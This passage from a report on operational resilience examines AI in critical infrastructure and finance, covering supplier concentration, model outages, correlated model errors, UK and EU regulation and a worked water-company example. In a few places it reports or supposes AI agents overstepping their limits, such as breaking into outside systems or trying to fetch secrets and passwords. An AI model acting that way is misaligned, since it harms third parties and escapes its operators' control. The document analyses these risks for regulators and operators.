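
Finance has some of the best data on shared suppliers, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report major IT incidents. Outside IT suppliers were involved in 48.7% of the serious incidents that Swedish firms reported between April 2025 and mid-October 2026, according to Realtid's *FI*, which covers a report by Sweden's financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen. Portfolio's *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) traced only about a fifth of major bank incidents to outside providers over a similar period. The Swedish figure also covers insurers and payment firms, and the two authorities may classify causes differently.

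Neither percentage estimates β, because a supplier's fault may affect only one customer, and two firms with no common supplier can still share a flaw in open-source software they both use. The published figures don't separate AI from other technology, but they show that suppliers differ greatly in how many firms they could disrupt. Finansinspektionen found that most of the thousands of IT suppliers serve only a few financial firms, but about one in ten has at least 50 contracts across more than 20 firms.

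The market for language models appears to be more concentrated. In *The AI Race Will Be Won By Countries That Can Recover*, Mukkamala, who runs a security company, cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for about 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. If ten operators each bought from one of those three, at least four would share a provider. The estimate covers all businesses, so it doesn't show how many essential services depend on any of the three. Mukkamala also describes a provider that sharply cut a coding start-up's direct access to its models with less than five days' notice. A supplier can therefore cause a shared failure through a commercial decision, without any technical fault.

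### Outages at one provider in November 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had two disruptions on 13 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* reports that users had trouble logging in to the Claude chat site and coding tool from 9:58 UTC, and that Anthropic declared the problem resolved two hours later. A second disruption began 71 minutes after that and lasted about two and a half hours. It affected the chat site, the coding tool, Anthropic's managed agents and the interface that other companies' software uses to access Claude.

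A separate Microsoft 365 outage on the same day broke the connection that lets Claude search a user's mail and calendar. Anthropic did not attribute its own disruptions to Microsoft's. A fault at either company could have stopped an operator's agent from reading maintenance requests in email.

Ten days later, errors rose on requests to five named Claude models and to others Anthropic did not name. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), a page from a site that tracks AI services, puts the duration at 1 hour 18 minutes. Anthropic identified the cause within eight minutes and deployed a fix ten minutes later. An operator's software set to switch from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Sonnet 5.5 in an emergency would have switched to a model with the same problem.

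The 13 November outage would have exceeded the water company's two-hour tolerance, but the shorter one on 23 November would not. If the company had run its pumps through such a service with no fallback, a 149-minute outage that began with the pumps off and the reserve at 1,000 cubic metres would have left the town about 240 cubic metres short. Neither account mentions an essential service stopping, and some requests probably still succeeded. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence that customers of one provider fail together than that such failures have harmed infrastructure.

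### Whether a second model gives real redundancy

A second model from a different provider would have helped on 23 November, but it gives less protection against wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard.

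On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the models matched 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than random choices would.

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to choose the same answer if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two, so an operator could buy both in good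 faith as independent backups.

The researchers also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom any sound method would reject, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

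An operator also needs to know how often two models are wrong on the same question, which the matching rates for wrong answers don't show. Suppose the water company has two language models sort fault reports into four categories, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The company accepts an answer when the models agree and sends every disagreement to an engineer. If the errors are independent and the wrong choices are random, the models will agree on a wrong category for 0.33% of reports.

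Now suppose both models tend to fail on the same difficult reports, so the second is wrong on half of the reports that the first gets wrong. If they choose the same wrong category in 60% of those shared errors, the company accepts a wrong answer for 3% of reports (0.10 × 0.5 × 0.6). The second model still removes 70% of the first one's errors, but it leaves nine times as many as the company would expect if it assumed the models' errors were independent. The engineer also has to review 12% of all reports.

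A language model that marks another model's answers in a test has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues found that the models they used as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake. An AI judge can therefore inflate the measured reliability of an operator's AI component. Engineers should check a sample of its verdicts against answers they have established independently.

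Choosing a weaker model because it makes different mistakes may not be the solution. In the hiring simulation, employers as a group matched human ratings best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this.

These results apply best to tasks that resemble the tests, such as classifying reports or answering questions about a manual. The exact percentages are less useful, because developers have since released newer models and real tasks rarely offer a fixed list of answers. The results don't apply to pump-scheduling models that companies train on their own flow records. But two of those models can fail together for other reasons, such as reading the same level sensor, using the same weather forecast or being trained on the same few heatwaves.

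The company can measure this overlap by running both pump models on the same 1,000 recorded situations. If each model is wrong in 20 and their errors are independent, both would be wrong in an average of 0.4 situations. If they instead choose the same wrong setting in 12 situations, comparing them exposes only 8 of the first model's 20 errors.

The old start-stop rule is simpler than a second model, but it may be a better backup because it needs no training data, weather forecast or AI supplier. Its main link with the pump model is their shared level sensor, and the company can remove that link by giving the rule its own gauge. Even a small remaining link matters when the target is strict. At Sizewell B, the failure probability targets for the two protection systems multiply to 10⁻⁷. If 1% of the secondary system's failures came from a cause that also disabled the primary, the chance that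 both failed would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, eleven times the requirement.

### Updates that reach everyone at once

A supplier can reduce the risk from a faulty update by releasing it to a few customers first. If one of the ten water companies installs each new version a week before the others, a fault that appears within that week stops the model in one town instead of ten.

Waiting to install a security fix creates a different risk because, as Portfolio explains, attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, then target systems that don't yet have it. The Bank of England expects AI to make financial firms update their software more often, and has warned that updates can themselves disrupt services, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). The Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury ask firms to repair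 more flaws, and faster, while controlling the risk of disruption (*The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models*). For an urgent fix, the water companies' supplier could shorten the trial from a week to a few hours, which would still catch a version that fails at startup but miss one that fails only at the morning peak.

### Direct oversight of technology suppliers

One customer usually has little power to inspect a large supplier or make it change. Finansinspektionen, Sweden's financial regulator, found that financial firms had inadequate control over some outsourced services where an outage could have serious consequences. The contracts for these services were complex and the suppliers were hard to replace. Authorities in the EU and UK can therefore oversee certain suppliers directly.

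Under DORA, the European supervisory authorities for finance can designate a technology provider as critical. One of them then becomes its lead overseer, with powers to request information, inspect the provider and recommend changes. In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate critical third parties. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can then make rules for the services those companies supply to financial firms. In both systems, financial firms still have their own duties to manage disruption.

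These powers apply whatever the cause of the disruption, so they can cover both AI used by operators and AI used by attackers. But they apply to an AI company only if the authorities designate it. If the authorities designate only the cloud provider that hosts a model, they can examine whether the servers will keep running, but not whether the model's answers are right. The water company would benefit only indirectly, for example if it uses a cloud provider that the authorities oversee because banks depend on it.

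### Exercises across a whole sector

In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England concluded that advances in AI were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It also found that AI was deepening the links between firms through common technologies and providers, and pointed to recent incidents in which people had struggled to control AI agents. The report therefore covers AI used by both operators and attackers, but it does not test either.

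The Bank plans to include a frontier AI scenario (one involving the most capable models available) in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how individual firms and the wider sector respond to disruption and restore services, and how the disruption could affect financial stability. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years.

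The 2027 scenario appears to concentrate on AI used by attackers, because Business Quarter describes it as part of preparing for sophisticated cyber incidents. The phrase "AI-related operational disruption" could also cover the failure of a model that banks use themselves, but the published description is unclear on this. The Bank would have good reason to include such failures, because internal system faults were the most common root cause of the serious incidents in Sweden, and malicious acts caused only a minority. Finansinspektionen warned against treating that as proof of a low threat, since attackers can prepare for a long time without appearing in incident reports.

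Business Quarter also reports two smaller exercises. In October 2026, the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, an industry body, simulated disruption at a global cloud provider. This tested the loss of a service on which operators' AI may run, though it did not test AI directly. The second exercise, planned for December, would test how financial authorities coordinate during several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. Business Quarter describes these as cyber security incidents, so the exercise is again more likely to concern AI used by attackers.

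The ten water companies could run a similar exercise for AI used by operators. On the same simulated morning, all ten would stop using the pump model and follow their own recovery plans, with the supplier taking part. The organisers would add up the demand for people and equipment that several companies share. Suppose six plans rely on the same contractor to run pumps by hand, and the contractor has enough crews for only two companies. The other four would have no one to run their pumps, even though all six plans would have passed when each company tested its own.

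### Monitoring and the Carnegie proposals

To choose a realistic scenario, a regulator has to know which operators depend on which suppliers. The RAND Europe framework for monitoring exposure to AI, fragility and safeguards should help. It covers AI used by operators, including fragility caused by reliance on a few vendors, loss of staff skills and failures that spread between connected systems.

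Nine of the ten water companies might be exposed because they let the model's recommendations take effect by default. The main source of fragility might be that eight of those nine use the same supplier. If only three of the eight had practised switching to their fallback in the past year, a failure at that supplier would leave five towns dependent on a fallback that had not been tested recently. A regulator could not learn this from any one company's results.

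RAND Europe is using interviews, surveys and scenario exercises, and checking the framework in workshops with operators, regulators and other specialists. The framework is a monitoring tool, so it can identify where to test but can't show that a fallback works. Its results will also depend on how complete operators' inventories of AI components are.

In December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published proposals for the United States. Their work also concerns AI used by operators, but it is a policy agenda rather than a test. They want governments and companies to manage AI in critical infrastructure according to the best practices for introducing advanced technology safely. They argue for starting now, because changes will become much more expensive once operators have built AI into their systems. They compare the present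 with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet and took on cyber risks that they still struggle to manage.

They also point out that the dependence runs both ways. Infrastructure increasingly relies on AI, while AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. Suppose a storm cuts power to a region, and the grid operator's restoration software runs in a data centre there. Once the data centre's backup power runs out, the operator can't run the software it needs to restore the electricity. A joint exercise could test for this by starting with the data centre already out of action and requiring the power, water and telephone companies to restart without it.

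## How operational resilience frameworks treat AI

Financial regulators' operational resilience frameworks offer a standard for judging how each company did in a joint exercise. They require an organisation to keep disruption to its important services within set limits, whatever the cause. Regulators assume that some failures will happen. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in a May 2026 speech that the committee's work on resilience "has never been about preventing all operational incidents". This assumption suits AI components, but a method designed around interruptions may not catch a model that keeps running and gives wrong answers.

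### The method, step by step

In the UK, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) introduced the method for banks, insurers and other financial firms in March 2022. They gave firms until March 2025 to show that they could stay within their limits. These rules don't bind the water company, but it can follow the same steps.

The company starts by identifying the important service from the customer's point of view. Under the FCA's rules, a service is important if disrupting it could cause intolerable harm to clients or threaten the financial system. For the town, the service is water at normal pressure, and pump scheduling is only part of providing it. If the company named the pump model as the service, it would focus on keeping the model running, when customers only need the pumps to run. In *From AI Regulation to Resilience Practice*, an article for the Business Continuity Institute,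 Strelczuk advises managers to ask which critical services depend on AI instead of whether the organisation uses it.

Next, the company maps everything the service needs. The FCA expects a map to cover people, processes, technology, facilities and information, including suppliers.

| Resource | Needed before the company bought the model | Added by the pump model |
|---|---|---|
| People | Control-room operators, crews who can run the pumps by hand | Engineer who checks recommendations, supplier's support staff |
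| Processes | Start-stop rule, manual pumping | Retraining, approval of new versions, switching to the fallback |
| Technology | Pumps, controllers, level sensor | The model, its server and its network link |
| Facilities | Pumping station, reservoir, control room | A data centre, if the supplier hosts the model |
| Information | Reservoir level | Flow readings, weather forecast, electricity price, training records |

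To turn this list into a map, the company also needs to show which items depend on each other. For example, the model and the start-stop rule both read the level sensor, so the company should draw a line from the sensor to each.

The map can also go out of date. The FCA requires firms to review their maps at least once a year and after any material change. A model retrained every month goes through twelve versions between annual reviews, but most of them need the same people, data and equipment as the version before. The company could keep the same map when a retraining stays within its advance change plan, and update it when the model gains a new input or supplier.

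The company then sets its impact tolerance, which is two hours without proper pumping. The FCA's definition requires a length of time and allows other measures alongside it. Those other measures matter more with AI, because a silent error often has no obvious starting time. During the five days in which the frozen sensor emptied the reservoir, the pumps ran too little but never broke down, so a limit stated only in hours of stopped pumping would not have applied. If the company had also required the reserve, measured on an independent gauge, to stay above 1,000 cubic metres, a loss of 600 cubic metres a day would have taken it below that limit after three days and eight hours, 40 hours before the water ran out.

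Banks face a similar difficulty. Oakes explained that firms must be able to make critical payments on their intended date even during a severe disruption. If an AI model sent a payment to the wrong account on the intended date, a bank that checked only the dates would record the payment as successful.

Once the company has set its limits, it tests whether it can stay within them in severe but plausible scenarios. The FCA wants these to vary in nature, severity and duration. Severity depends largely on timing. A 110-minute switch to the fallback seems fast enough when the reservoir is full, but it leaves people without supply if the server fails at the start of the morning peak with only 1,000 cubic metres left. A scenario lasting several days also tests whether the company has enough staff to run the pumps by hand. To vary the nature of the disruption, the company could leave the model running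 but make its recommendations wrong.

Finally, the company fixes the weaknesses it found and tests again. It could fill the reservoir to 2,000 cubic metres before each morning peak, which is enough to cover a 110-minute switch. It could also let the operator withdraw the model without asking the duty manager, which would save 20 minutes. Written permission alone may not change what staff do. Oakes had often seen capable staff who knew what to do in a crisis hold back for fear of blame, and she told firms that delegate such decisions not to complain when someone makes one.

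The FCA's rules require the firm's board to review and approve a written self-assessment of all this work. The firm also needs a plan for communicating with customers and others during a disruption. The FCA's latest review of these assessments found good progress but warned firms not to treat resilience as a standalone exercise, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq.

### UK and EU frameworks compared

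The EU divides operational resilience among three laws. DORA has applied to financial firms since January 2025. The NIS2 directive covers the security of network and information systems across much of the economy. The Critical Entities Resilience (CER) directive covers other threats to essential services, such as floods, sabotage and accidents. Each EU country implements the two directives through its own laws, so the details differ.

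| Framework | Whom it binds | What it protects | Testing it demands | Does it name AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK financial rules | Banks, insurers, larger investment firms, exchanges and payment firms | Important services, for the sake of customers, markets and financial stability | Scenario tests that show the firm can stay within its impact tolerances | No |
| DORA | About twenty kinds of financial firm | The technology that supports financial services | Yearly tests of systems behind critical or important functions, and of continuity plans; threat-led tests for selected firms | No separate duty |
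| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, water, transport and health | Network and information systems, and the services that rely on them | A procedure for assessing whether security measures work; no fixed set of tests | Only in its preamble, as a tool for defence |
| CER | Organisations that governments identify as critical in 11 sectors | Essential services, against natural and man-made hazards | A risk assessment at least every four years, with exercises among the ways to prepare staff | No separate duty |

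All four frameworks can apply to an AI component because of the service or system it belongs to. They differ most in how precisely they define success. UK financial firms have to set a limit on disruption and show that they can stay within it. DORA also requires firms to analyse their tolerance for disruption, but it gives much more detail about tests.

DORA's examples of tests include vulnerability scans, source code reviews, scenario-based tests, performance tests and end-to-end tests. A source code review is of little use for a trained model, and performance tests usually check speed under load. A bank could therefore complete a full annual programme without measuring how often its fraud model is wrong. It could add that measurement to a scenario-based test, but DORA does not specifically require it. DORA's yearly tests of continuity plans are more directly useful because they must include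 a switch from the main system to the backup. For an AI component, that could mean switching off the model and running on the fallback.

If the water company were in the EU and its government had identified it as critical, both directives would apply to it. NIS2 would cover the model's server and the network that carries its data, and CER would cover a flood at the pumping station. A frozen level sensor could fall under both, because it is faulty physical equipment that feeds false data into a network. Neither directive would require a limit in hours, so the company's two-hour tolerance would still be its own choice. Governments had until July 2026 to identify critical entities, and the main CER duties begin ten months after an organisation receives notice, so some operators will not have to meet them until 2027.

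### The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Outside finance, the closest UK counterpart to NIS2 is the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would amend. According to the government's *Summary of the Bill*, the Bill is meant to protect services people rely on every day, such as electricity, safe tap water and the National Health Service.

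The regulations already cover operators in healthcare, energy, drinking water, transport and digital infrastructure. According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*, the Bill would add many managed service providers, which run IT for other organisations, and data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if they serve only their owner. It would also add companies that remotely control consumer appliances with a combined load of at least 300 megawatts, or about 43,000 home car chargers at seven kilowatts each. A company that controlled that many chargers would come under the rules whether or not it used AI to schedule them. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers, which might include the supplier of a widely used pump model.

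The Bill was still before Parliament on 28 November 2026. MPs had considered the Lords' amendments four days earlier, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Under the proposed rules, an organisation would send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Significant incidents that affect system security would qualify even if they had not yet disrupted a service.

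The government changed its position on AI as the Bill went through Parliament. In February, a committee of MPs debated amendments that would have required incident reports to identify any machine-learning systems involved and to flag failures of a kind not seen before in the sector, even if someone had prevented the harm. In the debate transcript, TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), the opposition's spokesman talks mostly about hackers using AI, although the wording would also have covered an operator's own model. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the Bill was "technology-agnostic" and that singling out AI would give undue priority to one source of risk. The committee withdrew the first amendment without a vote.

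By autumn, the government was working on its own AI provisions. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that the government had widened the data providers must consider when deciding whether to report an incident. On 12 October, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, the government announced that it would explore stronger protection for essential services and ways to report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the announcement contained no new power, timetable or obligation on AI developers. She also warned that any reporting duty might fall only on the operators harmed by an incident.

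A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that further regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. The amendment answered part of Polo's criticism because it would give ministers a new power, but it left the details for later.

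Commentators disagree about how far that power would reach. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it as very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Miller, in *Cyber security*, considers it too narrow. He writes that it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and that the minister could not immediately give MPs an example. Miller sells AI security software, so he has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but he gives a useful case from his own company. An agent tried to fetch secrets from live systems, and other defences stopped it. Because no incident followed, any report would have been voluntary.

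The pump model would probably fall outside a clause on loss of control, because the operator could have overridden it at any time during the five days the sensor was frozen. Whether the Bill's ordinary reporting rules covered the incident might also depend on its cause. If an attacker froze the sensor, the company's systems were no longer secure, but it is less clear whether the rules would cover a sensor that wore out. Staff might not learn the cause until long after the 24-hour notice was due.

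### The case for relying on existing rules

The argument that these frameworks already suffice for AI has three premises: regulators govern outcomes, so the technology doesn't matter; customers experience an AI failure as a disruption to a service; and the tests that firms already run would reveal the failure.

There are good arguments for the premise about outcomes. Customers who lose their water suffer the same harm whether or not AI caused the loss. A law written only for AI would also miss some closely related problems, such as the start-stop rule's reliance on the same level sensor. Narayan's objection in February was therefore reasonable as a principle for drafting law, even though the government later made an exception.

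Existing frameworks are also quicker to use because many organisations already have the people and procedures for them. Strelczuk cites a Business Continuity Institute survey in which 72.5% of organisations ran a resilience programme, usually led by a business continuity manager. Because the institute ran the survey, the sample may overrepresent organisations that take resilience seriously. Strelczuk recommends using the ordinary change process for changes to AI models and adding AI to existing recovery plans. But he warns that an AI system can stay available while its output gets worse, so continuity teams need thresholds that separate ordinary variation from an incident.

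Outcome rules also cover only the outcomes they specify, which are mostly disruptions to an organisation's own services. Suppose an agent that plans maintenance for the water company breaks into a supplier's database while looking for spare parts. This harms the supplier, but the town's water supply continues and the company stays within its impact tolerance.

### Silent errors and the March 2026 incident definition

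The premise that AI failures appear as service disruption is weaker, and the UK's financial regulators have already gone beyond it in one respect. In March 2026, the FCA and PRA published a shared definition of an operational incident, which takes effect on 18 March 2027. An incident is a disruption or a series of linked events that does at least one of two things:

- disrupts the delivery of a service to an external end user, such as a customer
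- compromises the availability, integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of data relating to that user

A firm therefore can't dismiss a failure just because its service kept running. The table applies the definition to four invented failures at a bank.

| Failure | Does it disrupt a service? | Does it compromise customer data? | Would the bank have to report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server for a payments model stops and payments arrive late | Yes | No | Yes, if the harm is serious enough |
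| A language model copies wrong addresses into customer records | No | Yes | Yes, if the harm is serious enough |
| A fraud model drifts and catches 80% of frauds instead of 90% | Arguably not | Probably not | Unclear |
| An agent tries to copy passwords and another control stops it | No | No | No, because it is a near miss |

The wrong addresses show why the reference to data integrity matters. Suppose the language model processes 4,000 letters a day and gets 0.5% of the addresses wrong. After 30 days the bank has 600 false records, though no system has stopped. Under a definition limited to lost service, these errors would not count until customers began to miss letters or payments.

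The drifting fraud model is harder to classify. It now misses 20 of every 100 frauds, up from 10, but payments go through on time and the bank's records are accurate. A regulator could argue that fraud protection is part of the service and that the bank has disrupted it. The bank could reply that no model catches every fraud and that catching 80% is within ordinary variation. The definition doesn't settle this, because it sets no standard for how often decisions should be right.

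Reporting rules also depend on the firm noticing the problem. Under the new rules, most larger firms must report an incident within 24 hours of deciding that it is reportable, and payment providers within four hours. Firms judge seriousness on the information available at the time. If the bank checks 50 of its 4,000 letters a day, it will find a wrong address about once every four days, by which time 80 letters will have had one. A clerk who finds a single wrong address will probably correct it and carry on.

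Excluding near misses is practical, because firms stop many small failures every day and regulators could not read a report on each one. But with AI, the exclusion also removes some of the most useful evidence. If ten banks each block the same agent from copying passwords, none has to report it, and an eleventh bank with weaker controls may get no warning. The FCA and PRA plan to review the rules after two years, which would be a good time to reconsider whether to exclude near misses involving agents.

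Firms will also have to keep a register of material arrangements with outside suppliers and send it to regulators every year. The register covers more than traditional outsourcing, so it should help regulators see which AI suppliers many firms share. It could still miss an AI component inside another product if the firm does not know it is there.

The water company's frozen sensor is the clearest example of the definition's limits. If the same wording applied to water, the failure would become a reportable incident only when the taps ran dry after five days. Until then, customers would have normal service, and the false reading would not count as compromised customer data because it concerns the reservoir.

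### Whether existing tests would reveal a silent error

Existing tests include some failures other than outages. The Bank of England's voluntary 2022 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test examined corrupted data in a UK retail payments scheme. Oakes concluded from it that firms should rehearse their backup arrangements with the payment scheme itself, and that banks can offer credit so customers can keep buying things in the meantime. The FCA's guidance also suggests the corruption, deletion or manipulation of critical data as a scenario. A firm that followed it could easily include a frozen sensor or a bank's wrong addresses. A model that gives bad answers from accurate data, as the pump model did when a pump wore out, fits that description less well.

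A resilience test's starting point matters more than its subject. The Bank's exercise is desk-based, and its organisers assume that controls have already failed so that firms can concentrate on response and recovery. This suits the study of how a disruption spreads through the financial system, but it leaves out the period before anyone notices a problem, when a silent error can do most of its damage.

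Suppose the water company ran a desk exercise in the same way, starting when the duty manager learns that the level reading is false. The manager takes 20 minutes to decide and staff take another 60 to start the pumps by hand, so the company records 80 minutes and passes its two-hour limit. In the real failure described earlier, staff took two hours to learn of the problem, so the interruption lasted 200 minutes and exceeded the limit. The exercise would have left out those first two hours.

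The company can fix this without a new framework. It can start the test when the sensor freezes, without telling anyone in the control room, and measure how long it takes someone to notice. It can also set a limit on the wrong output it will accept, in addition to its limit on lost service. Existing rules allow both, but a firm can meet many of their requirements without doing either. The best tests allowed under these rules would therefore reveal AI failures, but an ordinary outage exercise often would not.

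### Calls for AI-specific tests and rules

MPs criticised the regulators more harshly in the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published in January. They argued that the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury risked serious harm to consumers and the financial system by waiting to see what happened. More than 75% of UK financial firms were already using AI, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI* (2026). The committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. It also asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and on how well senior managers need to understand the AI they oversee (Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026)).

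The committee wanted tests that would prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems, for example if many trading models sold the same shares at once. A firm can't easily find this risk by testing only its own resilience, because each model may be working as its owner intended. The proposal addresses that problem well, but it would do little to detect a drifting fraud-detection model inside one bank, since that failure need not affect any market.

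The Bank of England rejected the criticism. In a letter published in April, Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told the committee that the Bank was already testing AI risks through scenario analysis and simulation. This included testing whether AI traders might act as a herd, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In the Bank's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, who chairs the committee, the Governor warned firms against treating frontier AI as a minor extension of existing cyber threats. He saw a risk that firms' testing and recovery would not keep up with the faster pace of software repairs.

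In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, Breeden (2026) went further than the Bank of England had before. She said "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," and thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. A rough calculation supports this view. If a bank's agents made 10,000 payments a day and a person spent 30 seconds checking each, the checks would take 83 hours, which is more than ten people could do in a working day.

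Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient. Cyprus Mail went further and called it the first time Breeden had signalled a need for bespoke AI regulation. Breeden herself said, more cautiously, that central banks must keep asking whether technology-agnostic rules remain sufficient, and that more sophisticated arrangements for governance and accountability "may be needed".

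Her doubts centred on trading and payments. Trading agents that respond to the same event in the same way could make a market fall faster, especially if their objectives have drifted from the ones their owners set. With payments, she asked how customers would authorise an agent to make many purchases, and who would be liable for a mistaken one. Both problems could arise while every bank's systems were working without interruption. An impact tolerance measures how long customers can go without a service, so it can't determine who should pay for an agent's mistake.

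Breeden wanted to strengthen the existing method for dealing with disruption. She urged authorities to treat simultaneous failures at several firms as more likely and to improve the stress tests for them. She also asked whether key firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from bare machines. Another possibility was for one bank to take over another's basic functions in an emergency, as Ukraine arranged in 2022.

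The Bank has also begun some of the AI-specific work that the committee asked for. It is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to simulate markets and find out which features of an AI agent's design lead to herding. Breeden suggested that the results might support market-wide controls that limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse. The work is still experimental and sets no test that firms must pass.

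The water company can deal with most of its pump model's failures by measuring wrong output as well as lost service, and by running tests that begin before anyone knows about the fault. Trading and payment agents also need rules on authority and liability, which resilience testing cannot provide.

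## AI rules and guidance for infrastructure operators

Resilience frameworks cover AI only as one part of a service. Governments, standards bodies and regulators have also written rules and guidance about AI itself, but few of these documents are law.

| Document | Where it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | EU | Law, applying to infrastructure from 2 December 2027 |
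| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | EU | Advice, published as a draft in May 2026 |
| Guidance on AI in OT from CISA and its partners | Seven countries | Advice |
| Planned profile for AI in critical infrastructure | US | Advice, at the concept stage |
| Functional safety standards | International | Voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them |
| Nuclear regulator's assessment guidance | Great Britain | Advice to inspectors, alongside binding site licences |
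| Energy regulator's AI guidance | Great Britain | Advice, alongside binding operating licences |

### Which infrastructure AI the EU counts as high-risk

The EU AI Act places its most detailed duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III, point 2 covers AI intended for use as a safety component in running what the law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts as six kinds of infrastructure: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Payment systems and sewage treatment are not on the list. The Act's preamble, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 55*, justifies the category by the risk of large-scale harm to life and health and of disruption to ordinary social and economic life.

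An AI system is a safety component if it is meant to fulfil a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people's health or safety, or property. The European Commission considers either condition sufficient, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. For example, AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component even if the supplier sells it to save fuel, because a failure could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire.

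By the same reasoning, the pump model would be a safety component if the water company were in the EU, because a bad setting could burst a main. But Recital 55 describes the safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property and that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. One of its examples is a system for monitoring water pressure. The pump model might not count under this description, because it helps to create the pressure. A recital guides interpretation but can't override the Act's articles, so the company could not safely assume that its model is exempt.

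Under the draft guidelines, a system must meet several conditions together to count as high-risk infrastructure AI, a test that McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls a "narrow gateway". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably use them as a benchmark anyway, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*.

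The supplier's stated purpose matters a great deal, and the Commission looks for it in sales material as well as technical documents. A supplier that advertises the pump model as protection against burst mains would struggle to argue later that the model only saves electricity. An operator can also change a system's status. If the water company used a general-purpose language model to decide when to shut the pumps down for safety, it could take on the supplier's duties under Article 25.

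Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare material for a person's assessment. The pump model is unlikely to qualify because its settings take effect by default.

Recital 55 also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The recital gives no reason, but the exclusion fits a definition centred on physical harm, and other EU laws already cover network security. An AI system that monitors network traffic and alerts the security team would be outside point 2. A system that also stops the pumps when the pressure looks abnormal would not qualify for the exclusion, because it has a second purpose.

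The exclusion could cover some systems that can interrupt supply. Suppose a security model checks a million connections a day and wrongly blocks one of them. If each mistake cuts a pump controller off from the network, the company has an unplanned interruption to control every day, although the model's only purpose is security. The company would have to find this risk through its own resilience tests.

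### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

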